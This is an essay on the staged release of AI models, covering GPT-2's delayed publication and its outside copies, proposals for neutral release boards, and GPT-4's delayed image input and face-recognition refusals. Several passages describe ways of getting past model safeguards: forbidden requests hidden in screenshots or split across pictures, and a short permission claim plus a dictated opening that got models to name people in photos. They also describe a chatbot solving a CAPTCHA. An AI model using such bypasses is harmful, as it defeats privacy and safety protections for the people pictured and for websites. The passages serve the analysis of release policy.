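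Self-interest can also favour withholding a model, which Marcus says brings a company publicity and a higher valuation. Critics who want more control say a company gains customers by releasing one. Since self-interest could explain either decision, it can't predict which one a company will make, and the charge of self-interest needs evidence about when companies lift their limits.

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the developer knows its system best and, unlike a committee, can change a hosted service within hours. Companies also sometimes give up revenue, as OpenAI did when it announced Voice Engine without putting it on general sale. But that restraint lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Zelikman supported OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 but didn't expect the field to regulate itself, arguing that some organisation will eventually do anything that is profitable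 and legal.

### The proposal for a staged release board

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should choose who gets early access to a model. They wanted outside researchers to audit each system before its general release. If the developer picks the auditors, people may suspect it of favouring friends or managing its image, and auditors may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. A board could protect critical auditors and choose people from more disciplines and parts of society.

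The board would have decided who got early access, which answers the charge of favouritism. But the proposal doesn't give the board a say over which features the developer withheld or when the general public got them, so the developer would still control the release date.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers shouldn't set release policy independently, since one careless release could harm everybody and companies are under pressure to move fast. It also argued that each expansion of access should depend on conditions, such as a set time having passed and the model having met a safety standard.

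Their "foundation models review board" would have reviewed individual applications. A developer would announce which models were available for study, and a researcher would submit a short proposal explaining the project, the access it needed and its risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would then make the final decision, and the community could see if it departed from the recommendation. The plan covered only research access and explicitly excluded products for ordinary customers, where most restrictions on voices, images and faces apply.

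Developers still choose their early users. OpenAI selected the partners who first tested Voice Engine, and Anthropic chose the companies that received Mythos. The developer is also the first to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable under the European Union's code of practice.

The closest thing to an outside decision on early access in 2026 came from the White House, which opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. It cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Liang and colleagues at Stanford wanted a neutral board to settle this question, but the administration was hardly neutral. It had only recently begun to repair relations with Anthropic after a dispute over military use of the company's software, as The Star's *White House against Anthropic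 expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes a government increasingly involved in who gets the most advanced systems. This involvement is a check on the developer, but it lacks the published proposals and recorded recommendations that Liang and colleagues had in mind.

### The factual questions behind the dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that past cases can help establish, such as how soon rivals release equivalents. If they usually match a withheld feature within two months, as Lipton expected for GPT-2, a longer restriction mostly affects the developer's own customers. The futility argument is much weaker if rivals take a year.

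The value of a delay also depends on whether anyone uses the time. If the same feature comes out a year later with the same faults, users have gone without it for very little benefit.

Some limits may be impossible to keep. Users may find ways around a block on certain voices or faces, or a competitor may sell what the developer withholds. Critics who want tighter control are relying on restrictions to last if someone enforces them, while critics who want fuller release expect restrictions to fail no matter who enforces them.

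The charge of self-interest would also gain support if developers repeatedly lifted limits just after competitors' launches and well before any new tests.

Developers sometimes state in advance what must happen before they widen access. This weakens the case for a separate board if they wait until they have met those conditions and outsiders can check that they have. But if developers drop or rewrite the conditions when it suits them, they still decide alone when to release a feature, even if they promised to release it only "when it is safe".

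## How soon others supply what was held back: GPT-2 and other downloadable models

GPT-2 is a good test of the claim that rivals soon supply whatever a developer holds back, because OpenAI and the people who copied the model recorded what they released and when. OpenAI withheld the largest model from the public for 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November 2019. For the last 75 of those days, anyone could download a comparable model built by two students.

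### The timetable

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI trained four sizes, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and at first published only the smallest. It withheld the other three, the training text and most of the training code. Accounts from that spring often mention models of 117 and 345 million parameters, which OpenAI later listed at 124 and 355 million.

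OpenAI released the small model under a standard open-source licence, with an added request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him that the company had considered using licences against misuse, but that nobody could enforce one against an authoritarian government, for example. The delay was therefore the only real control OpenAI had over people outside its partnerships.

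In May OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter model. It also released a simple detector and a collection of text from its larger models, so that people could study the larger models' writing without having the models. Around the same time it began sharing the two largest sizes with selected research groups, which had to keep to an agreed project and couldn't pass the files on. It released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. Miles Brundage defended this incremental release in the 2025 dispute over GPT-2.

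| Date in 2019 | Day | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | OpenAI | Published the 124-million model |
| May | | OpenAI | Published the 355-million model and began sharing larger ones with partners |
| Late May | | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Published Grover's smaller generators and its training code |
| 6 June | 112 | Connor Leahy | Announced a 1.5-billion copy, which he later decided not to publish |
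| 20 August | 187 | OpenAI | Published the 774-million model |
| 22 August | 189 | Two Brown University students | Published a 1.5-billion copy |
| September | | Salesforce | Published CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |
| September | | Grover's developers | Published their largest generator |
| 5 November | 264 | OpenAI | Published the 1.5-billion model |

OpenAI first widened access to the full GPT-2 model about three months after launch, if we count its research partnerships. On 20 August it wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of that size. An outside equivalent came out two days later, 189 days after launch. OpenAI released the full model to everyone 264 days after launch.

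### How outsiders built their own

To copy a language model, a team needs the code, a large amount of text and enough computing power. OpenAI's paper described the method, and the code OpenAI published with the small model set out the model's structure. Leahy told Shevlane that this was "basically 80% of what you need". The text came from public web pages, so anyone could collect something similar, and computing power was the main obstacle.

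Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version of the full GPT-2 model with Google's help. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May. He had never used Google's machine-learning chips or worked with this kind of model before. He spent 600 to 800 euros of his own, and a Google programme for researchers and startups gave him free computing worth about $43,000. At one point he nearly gave up because the chips he was using lacked the memory for the full model. When the Google team asked him for feedback, he mentioned that he would have needed a cluster of chips, and the team lent him one. The final training run took about a week.

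The resulting model was much worse than Leahy had thought. In his *Addendum*, he admitted to several beginner's mistakes in testing it, such as letting the test text mix with the training text, so that the model was partly graded on passages it had already seen. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little text, and that another month and more money would have produced a far better model. Leahy, an undergraduate, had come close to copying GPT-2 but hadn't supplied an equivalent. He did publish a smaller model, which was slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter model OpenAI had released in May and was technically the largest GPT-2 model the public could get for a while.

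Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two students at Brown, did supply an equivalent. Neither had worked on language models before, as they and their colleagues stress in *OpenGPT-2* (2019). They adapted Grover's published training code to GPT-2's task of predicting the next word. Following OpenAI's brief description of its own training text, they gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, then removed near-duplicates, very short texts and anything not in English. They also removed Wikipedia, because researchers use its articles to test models. Shevlane notes that the finished model generally predicted text slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

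The students estimated in their post that training such a model cost about $50,000. The post originally gave $500,000, the value of all the free Google computing they used, but they removed that figure because they thought it was misleading. They had trained ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could probably train one for under $10,000. Jeremy Howard had guessed $100,000 when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which was if anything too high.

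The students' collection of text stayed in use much longer than their model. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so other researchers who wanted to train similar models used the students' version. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in April 2023.

Google had a commercial reason to give away computing power. Developers have to tailor the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, and Gokaslan explained that for a time it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on anyone else's. Every published project advertised the chips, which companies would have to rent if they wanted to build on the work. The Google team asked the students to release their model quietly because it didn't want headlines about handing out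 dangerous computing power. The Grover and CTRL papers also thank Google's cloud staff for help.

In August the chip maker NVIDIA responded by publishing code for training such models on its own hardware. It had used the code to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model, more than five times the size of GPT-2. NVIDIA didn't publish the model, but Gokaslan thought a high-school student with enough money could have trained one with the code. Two hardware companies stood to gain from making copying easier, while OpenAI was trying to slow it down.

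Some of the outside models were also better suited to propaganda than the one OpenAI was withholding. Critics had doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, partly because users could type an opening but had little control over what followed. Grover wrote articles to match a given headline and web address, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. CTRL let users choose a writing style, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy theory page.

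Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI before publishing CTRL and listed uses it asked people to avoid, though it admitted that the list had no legal force. Grover's developers published their largest generator the same month, reasoning that it could do little harm now that several other large models were public.

### A delay of four to seven months

Shevlane estimates that the staged release gained four to seven months, which fits the dates of the outside releases he describes. Grover appeared in late May, a little under four months after OpenAI's announcement. The Brown students' model followed at just over six months, and CTRL appeared in September, at nearly seven.

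The lower estimate, four months, depends on how one counts Grover. Its developers withheld the largest generators from the public in May, but Zellers checked researchers who asked for them only by searching for their names online, so a careful liar might have obtained a copy. The developers had also published their largest detector, an adapted version of the generator, and Shevlane leaves open whether an attacker could have recovered the generator from it. Unless someone obtained the generator in one of these ways, the earliest date for an outside equivalent is 22 August, and six months is a better estimate than four.

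The estimate measures how long the public went without an equivalent model. Some of that time would have passed regardless of what OpenAI asked of other developers, because gathering the text, writing the code and training a model takes months. How much time OpenAI's example added depends on how many groups could have published sooner and chose not to.

Several groups apparently could have released a model comparable to the full GPT-2 before OpenAI did, but they held back. Hugging Face, which normally published its work freely, trained its own GPT-2 model soon after the announcement. In May it promised not to release a bigger one until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that this seemed only fair, given how much the company had borrowed from OpenAI, and that the company expected OpenAI to release its model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the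 danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the subject. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters for a study of detection and didn't publish it. If Hugging Face had published a full-size copy in May, the delay would have lasted about three months.

Most of the groups that held back were companies. Shevlane attributes this to a company's ability to review papers before publication and tell its staff not to release a model, and to its lawyers and press officers, who worry about bad publicity. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee he interviewed, said NVIDIA had kept its weights private for that reason. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Salesforce was a large exception among companies, because it published its model after discussing the ethics at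 length.

No agreement bound any of these groups. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI had invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss publishing risky work. The guests couldn't agree on whether companies should check papers for possible malicious uses before publication. Neither the Brown students nor Salesforce contacted OpenAI's policy team before releasing their models. The students had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's creators and got no reply, so OpenAI missed the chance for a conversation like the one it had with Leahy.

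Withholding continued after GPT-2. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters but kept the weights private, which Cameron attributed to worries about machine-written text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, had told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that staged release did little good for GPT-2, which was too easy to copy, but might give later developers an alternative to publishing everything at once.

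### What OpenAI knew when it released the last model

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it listed five findings from the previous nine months. Only two of them favoured the release.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the last increase in size added little credibility, which made it more inclined to release the largest model.

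This reasoning depends on the starting point. The largest model's credibility score was only 0.19 higher than that of the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had itself released eleven weeks earlier. It was 0.84 higher than the 355-million-parameter model's score, and most of that gain came with the August release of the 774-million model. A developer that compares each model only with its own previous release may find every step small and never ask whether the total is acceptable. Propagandists also care about more than credibility. A model that produces a usable article on the second attempt saves them work compared with one that needs ten, even if readers find the chosen articles equally believable.

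OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 wasn't misused, as OpenAI acknowledged, because the company couldn't know about every threat.

The other findings gave less reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models produced propaganda for each. Automatic detectors often missed this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way, including the three sizes that were already public.

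OpenAI had meanwhile trained another language model to tell the largest GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. This detector caught about 95% of the machine-written text, which fell short of the standard OpenAI had suggested in August. The company acknowledged that the detector was too weak to rely on without human judgement and other clues, such as information about the account that posted the text. OpenAI published it anyway to help researchers, knowing that people could use it to practise evading detection.

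One could reasonably argue that releasing the model would improve defences against its misuse. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that training a detector on such text made it more accurate and robust. Cohen had told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. However, OpenAI's research partners already had the full model. The fifth finding, that the field lacked standards for studying bias in language models, was no particular reason to release this one in November.

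The test results alone therefore don't explain the decision. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to it. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had continued with its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

Both accounts can be true. If OpenAI had considered only the outside models, it could have published its own in late August, when withholding it stopped protecting anyone, but it waited another 75 days. But its plan to publish the full model predated the Brown release, and it already knew of several private replications. Most likely, OpenAI expected to finish the sequence unless it discovered serious misuse, and the outside models removed most of the remaining argument for stopping. In that case, the partners' research could have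 prevented the release but did little to bring it about.

### Whether the feared harm came

In February 2019 OpenAI warned that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Five years later, Jack Clark concluded in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), that all of this had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later. The harm also seemed less significant to him than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been to fill the web with low-grade writing for money, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

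Clark thinks the forecast was wrong because OpenAI's staff imagined an evil version of their own company, with the same skill and resources, and few such organisations exist. Misuse grew when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use, just as the abuse of synthetic images grew once people had simple tools for making them. He also regrets that OpenAI supported only one of its fears with an experiment, which compared machine-written news with real news.

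Later evidence on propaganda mostly supports his view. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russia-linked website that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the old ones. OpenAI had feared something similar in 2019, but this happened four years later and with a newer model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI to manipulate people as documented but not yet widespread.

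This history suggests that the delay itself prevented little harm. If it had prevented much, we would expect the harm to have appeared once the delay ended. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 after 5 November 2019, and the Brown students' version was available even earlier, yet the large disinformation campaigns that OpenAI's staff worried about did not follow. The model was less useful to propagandists than the staff had assumed.

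Clark now suspects that OpenAI's delay in publishing GPT-2 led more people to copy it, because more of them wanted to prove the company wrong. He names Grover, CTRL and the Brown students' model as examples.

The evidence that withholding GPT-2 encouraged others to copy it is mixed. Leahy was certainly attracted by the mystery, and the Brown students added "because you can too" to their title. But Zellers built Grover to find out what a propagandist could do and how to detect it, Salesforce wanted a model that users could steer, and the hardware companies wanted to sell chips. Some of this work would have gone ahead even if the full model had been released immediately. An immediate release would have led to fewer copies partly because the original would have been available from the first day. For someone worried about misuse, that is worse than having several copies six months later.

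Clark's point about cost is stronger. He takes a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that the same job cost about $250 in 2024, because computing had become cheaper and training methods more efficient. When the price falls 200-fold in five years, a developer cannot hope to keep a model of this size out of people's hands permanently, but this is a weaker objection to a nine-month delay. Clark still stands by one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should track how capable AI systems are becoming and how they spread through society.

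### Stable Diffusion, Llama 2 and Chameleon

Stability AI always planned to publish the weights of Stable Diffusion, which soon became a competitor to OpenAI's DALL·E 2. It first offered the model only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked after 12 days, ending that stage early. OpenAI took a similar risk when it gave the full GPT-2 to its partners, because a single leaked copy could have made the model public. Three months later, there was still no public copy.

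When Meta released its language model Llama 2 in July 2023, it published versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but delayed the one with 34 billion. It explained that it hadn't had time to red-team that version sufficiently, meaning to have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A model twice the size was available the same day, so the delay can't have kept a new level of ability from the public, and few people had a strong reason to copy the missing model. Meta never published the general-purpose 34-billion model, but in August 2023 it released one of the same size for writing computer code, which it had built from the withheld model.

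In 2024, Meta released Chameleon, a model that could work with both text and images, with its image output disabled. Outside researchers restored the ability within weeks. The published weights could still support image output, whereas OpenAI had withheld the weights themselves. That difference probably affects how soon others can supply what was held back more than the model's size or cost does. OpenAI had a six-month head start on the Brown students, who needed a large amount of donated computing to replicate what it hadn't published.

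For models in general, the wait for a downloadable equivalent has shortened. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. An equivalent of GPT-2 took twice as long to appear. Epoch AI's estimate uses an index of overall ability, so it doesn't measure how soon others would match a particular voice or image feature. But if a withheld ability followed the average, a developer that held it back for nine months would restrict only its own customers for the last six.

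## Whether the delay made the feature safer: GPT-4's image input

The GPT-2 model that OpenAI published in November 2019 was the same one it had withheld in February. With GPT-4's image input, OpenAI could use the delay to change the product, because the model stayed on computers that OpenAI and its partners controlled.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 on text and images in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). The company announced the model on 14 March 2023 and showed it writing the code for a web page from a drawing, but customers could send it only text. OpenAI began releasing image input to paying ChatGPT users on 25 September, 195 days later. API customers got it on 6 November, 237 days after the announcement. Both figures leave out at least ten weeks before the announcement when OpenAI already had the trained model.

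### From one partner to paying customers

Be My Eyes was the only outside company that could send images to GPT-4 on the day of the announcement. The Danish startup runs an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who help with tasks such as identifying a product or navigating an airport. Its employees had been testing an automated volunteer since early February, and OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a page about the partnership, predicted that users would have it within weeks.

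For most people the wait was much longer. From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool, by then called Be My AI. The group grew to 16,000 by September and requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. The testers were still only about 3% of the app's 500,000 blind and low-vision users.

OpenAI also gave access to more than a thousand other testers over three months. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had the model too, and in June it began showing image input to some users of its Bing chatbot. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found the feature in his account without notice. If we count Bing, access first widened about three months after GPT-4's launch.

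### What the testers found

These testers used the withheld feature itself, so OpenAI didn't have to infer how people would use it from a weaker version. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, photographed the dispensers in a hotel shower and learned which one held shampoo. He told the *New York Times*, in a July 2023 story reprinted by the Deccan Herald, that he could now "interrogate images" by asking follow-up questions. When a caption described a woman only as blond and happy, the chatbot added that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror.

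The tool also made mistakes with great confidence. It described buttons on Mosen's remote control that weren't there, and it told another tester about a dish that wasn't on the menu. Be My Eyes found that such errors became rarer and less serious during the trial, and that the tool got better at reading printed text. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

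OpenAI examined a sample of the other testers' requests from July and August, looking for attempts to name people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to block bots. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" This figure doesn't measure how often people tried to identify someone, because it combines questions about faces with questions about everything else. But it does suggest that people would ask for names in ordinary use, without planning to misuse the tool.

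### What OpenAI changed before release

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, state sensitive traits such as their age or race, or draw conclusions about them that the picture couldn't support, which it called "ungrounded inferences". For example, a user might upload a photograph and ask what job a woman has, or which of two people is more dangerous. Early versions often answered such questions with stereotypes. When testers asked for advice for a woman in a picture, an early version focused on her weight.

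To test the refusals, OpenAI used public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to stand in for private individuals. The model refused to identify people more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at naming them fell to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The 0% therefore reflects the refusals and doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to recognise faces. Scoring 0% on the employees was not much of an achievement, because the tool could recognise Sam Altman but not other people at the company, according to Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI.

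OpenAI also had to deal with requests whose text and pictures were harmless separately but dangerous together. A user could write "how do I", add a picture of a knife, write "the", and finish with a picture of some people. To make training examples of this kind, OpenAI had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful short phrases in each question from its existing collection of forbidden questions, then replaced those phrases with images from the web. Human reviewers removed poor matches. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and all the requests for unfounded inferences.

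Another trick was to put a forbidden question inside the picture, for example as a screenshot, where a filter that checks only typed text would miss it. OpenAI added software that extracts text from images and passes it to the same kind of filter. The company then tested the model and filter together on screenshots of known forbidden requests, and they met its internal target of refusing 100% of them. This software can't catch a request made entirely of pictures, so the model itself has to be trained to refuse those.

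The largest improvements OpenAI reported were in the style of refusals, which it wanted to be brief and free of lecturing. The share of refusals in the correct style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice, and from 7.5% to 50% for unfounded inferences. Brevity may make refusals somewhat safer, because a long refusal can repeat the stereotype it is supposed to avoid. But a long refusal also withholds the answer, so these gains don't mean that fewer dangerous answers got through.

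### How much the internal tests prove

These results are good evidence that OpenAI changed the model before releasing it. The system card includes pairs of answers in which an early version complies with a request and the launch version declines. The results are weaker evidence about how the model would behave with millions of customers, because OpenAI wrote most of the test prompts, ran the tests and chose which results to publish.

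The tests may also have been small. OpenAI didn't give the number of prompts, but all three percentages for illicit advice fit a set of 36, with 35 refusals overall and the number in the correct style rising from 16 to 26. They also fit some larger sets. If the set had 36 prompts, one more failure would have lowered the refusal rate by almost three percentage points.

A high refusal rate also does not show whether the model answers permitted questions. A model that refused to discuss any photograph with a person in it would get a perfect score on the identification test but would be no help with a family album. The GPT-4 card describes the refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect" but does not report how often the model refused harmless requests. OpenAI later checked permitted requests too when it tested GPT-4o's voices.

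Outside experts also tested the model, and some of the problems they found remained at launch. The model gave inconsistent readings of medical scans and could confuse the patient's left and right sides, which might lead a doctor to treat the wrong side. OpenAI judged it unfit for any medical use. The model recognised only some hate symbols, and it could praise a lesser-known hate group when shown the group's emblem. When testers showed it several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured the state whose flag came first.

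CAPTCHAs are a clearer case of a known risk that OpenAI accepted. The company warned in its system card that an easily available CAPTCHA solver could help automated programs get past websites' defences, but it didn't include CAPTCHAs in its list of requests to refuse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already used the Bing version to solve one in July. The chatbot read both words correctly and noted that such puzzles are meant to keep out bots like itself.

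The delay therefore made the feature safer in the areas where OpenAI focused, mainly questions about people and forbidden text inside images. The feature still made errors in medicine, and OpenAI warned about them when it released the feature.

### The dispute over blurred faces

OpenAI narrowed its restriction in September 2023. Customers could now upload photographs, including ones of people, but the model wouldn't name anyone in them. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* noted that month that this applied even to famous people, and that the model also refused to judge whether two pictures showed the same person.

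Blind testers had faced a stricter version of this limit during the trial. By July the app had stopped giving Mosen information about people's faces, with the explanation that they had been obscured for privacy. He was disappointed and thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. Others wanted to know what the people they met looked like, enjoy family photographs or check their own appearance. One tester said how much it had meant to hear descriptions of relatives who had died.

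Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) sided with the testers a week before the general release. The company agreed that identifying people raised complicated legal questions, but it was asking only for descriptions of them. It argued that leaving out faces widened the cultural gaps that blind people wanted to close. It also warned that the app might refuse some pictures altogether while the two companies looked for a solution.

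The legal problem was consent. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's permission before using their biometric information, which includes faceprints, the measurements that software uses to recognise a face. A blind person can agree to an app's terms but can't give permission for a stranger in the picture, so an exemption for blind users would have been hard to arrange through the app's terms alone.

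OpenAI had good reason to avoid a lawsuit like the one the American Civil Liberties Union brought against Clearview AI under the Illinois law in 2020. Clearview built a search engine for faces from what it says are 30 billion images, many of them copied from websites. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop offering the service to individual customers anywhere in the United States.

This is a much better argument against naming people than against describing them. An app can report that a woman has grey hair and is smiling without comparing her face with anyone else's. Description has risks too, and OpenAI also worried that the model would misjudge people's gender or emotions. But the remedy for those errors is more careful answers, whereas blurring every face also removes the harmless details. OpenAI apparently came to agree, since it said in the September card that it was designing safeguards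 that would let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone.

The refusal to compare two pictures is harder to defend on privacy grounds. A reader of Understanding AI suggested that the law should treat face recognition differently depending on who supplies the known faces. An app that searches its own database can reveal a stranger's identity, whereas an app that searches a user's labelled photographs can mostly find people the user already knows. Under such a rule, a blind woman could store a picture of her brother and ask whether he was in the room, a request GPT-4 as released would have refused.

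GPT-4 was also a poor tool for identifying strangers. Agarwal said it could recognise mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, and was far less thorough than face-search services such as Clearview and PimEyes. She also worried that it might misidentify people, for example by inventing a name for somebody almost famous or confusing one technology executive with another. Refusing to name people prevents such mistakes, even when a better tool could have named them correctly.

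Technology companies had withheld face recognition before. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built the technology and withheld it. Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook later experimented with it, but none of them launched a search engine for strangers' faces. Clearview's founder began building one in about 2017. He said he was no expert, and he relied on methods that academic researchers had published. The voluntary restriction had lasted about six years before an outsider started work on an equivalent, far longer than OpenAI managed with GPT-2. Understanding AI concluded that companies' restraint wouldn't be enough and that the United States needed a federal law.

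### Chips, safety and the race with Google

Safety work explains part of the six-month wait, but OpenAI also lacked GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI models. In May 2023 Altman met about 20 developers and company founders in London. One of them, Raza Habib of the AI company Humanloop, published an account of the meeting, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. He listed image input among OpenAI's plans for 2024 and wrote that the company couldn't extend it to everyone "until after more GPUs come online".

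This account is second-hand. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported that Habib's post was removed at OpenAI's request, and neither Habib nor OpenAI immediately replied to Kahn's questions. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* nevertheless attributed the lack of image input to the shortage.

Another delayed feature supports this explanation. In March OpenAI had also announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle about four times as much text at once. Few of the selected customers had received it by June, and Altman blamed this delay on the lack of chips too. Longer documents don't raise the privacy problems that faces do. If OpenAI was short of chips for this feature, it was probably short of them for images too, whatever its safety tests showed.

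The shortage doesn't fully explain the release date either. OpenAI released image input in September 2023, at least three months earlier than Altman had reportedly expected. The company may have obtained chips sooner than planned or moved image input ahead of other work.

Competition would explain a change of priorities. In September The Information, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI was racing to release image input before Google launched Gemini, which could also handle pictures. The report's information was incomplete, because it said only Be My Eyes had received the feature and overlooked the thousand other testers and the Bing users. The Decoder's *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"* also expected OpenAI to time the release to counter Google. Gemini didn't come out until December, so only the expectation of its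 launch could have influenced OpenAI.

Some chatbots already accepted pictures. Scientific American's *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound. Here's How* dates the first similar features in Google's Bard to May 2023. By July, Bard could analyse uploaded images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. If Bard's version was good enough to count, an outside equivalent therefore appeared two to four months after GPT-4's launch. Bing's chatbot doesn't count as an outside equivalent, because Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology.

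OpenAI continued testing image input through the summer and published a detailed card when it released the feature. If these products had pushed OpenAI to release it, we might have expected a release in July or August. The later release is what we would expect of a developer waiting for its safeguards. However, OpenAI had never announced what the safeguards had to achieve, and outsiders learned about the 100% target for screenshots only from the document that reported OpenAI had met it.

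Google and Microsoft also show that a company could release image input sooner with cruder protection. Bard deleted any uploaded picture of a person, and Bing blurred the faces. Both methods protect strangers' privacy at least as well as a refusal that works 98% of the time, although Bing also suggested other websites where a user might look for the person. If preventing face recognition had been OpenAI's only remaining concern, it could have released the feature in July with blurred faces. The extra months let GPT-4 answer harmless questions about people, which helped users more than the strangers in their photographs.

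Most likely, a chip shortage kept OpenAI from offering image input to the general public in the spring, and the company used the time for safety work it considered necessary anyway. The coming release of Gemini then gave it a reason to find enough chips by September. None of these three explanations by itself accounts for both the length of the delay and its end.

### Which assistants name people now

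In the summer of 2023 the chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all avoided identifying people, even though Google's own visual search tool, Lens, correctly named Altman from a photograph. By the summer of 2025 their practices had diverged, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named Barack Obama, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. It also named four actors in costume on a film poster that appeared after its training data ended, so it was recognising the faces and not just matching a picture from its training data. Google therefore relaxed its chatbot's limit sometime between July 2023 and mid-2025.

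Open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba also named Obama. They were less reliable with other people. Mistral's model mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive, which was the kind of error Agarwal had predicted.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 still declined to name any of these people when asked directly. But both gave correct names after a user told them they had permission and dictated the opening words of the answer. The models could still recognise famous faces, and a short instruction was enough to get around the training that stopped them from naming people.

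OpenAI's own tests found a similar weakness. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that it still trained the models to refuse to identify people from images. Both models, and the earlier o1, scored 100% on ordinary requests. On requests designed to trick them, o3 scored 95%, o4-mini 88% and o1 77%. A high score on ordinary requests therefore doesn't show that a model will reliably refuse when people try to get around the rule. The 2023 figure of more than 98% came from a different test, so comparing it with these scores doesn't show whether the refusals had become stronger or weaker.

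OpenAI's ban on naming people had thus lasted more than two years after the GPT-4 announcement, compared with six and a half months for the ban on images as a whole. It is harder to tell what happened next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, describes a new set of image tests that the company created to cover hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. None of them concerned identifying people. The card also reports that the agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks, but it doesn't mention photographs in that test.

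The later cards are similar. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, cover only hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reuses the ChatGPT agent tests. Neither vision section reports a refusal rate for naming people or a change to the rule. OpenAI may have kept the rule but stopped reporting on it in these sections, or it may have relaxed the rule without noting the change there. The last clear evidence that its models refused to name people dates from 2025.

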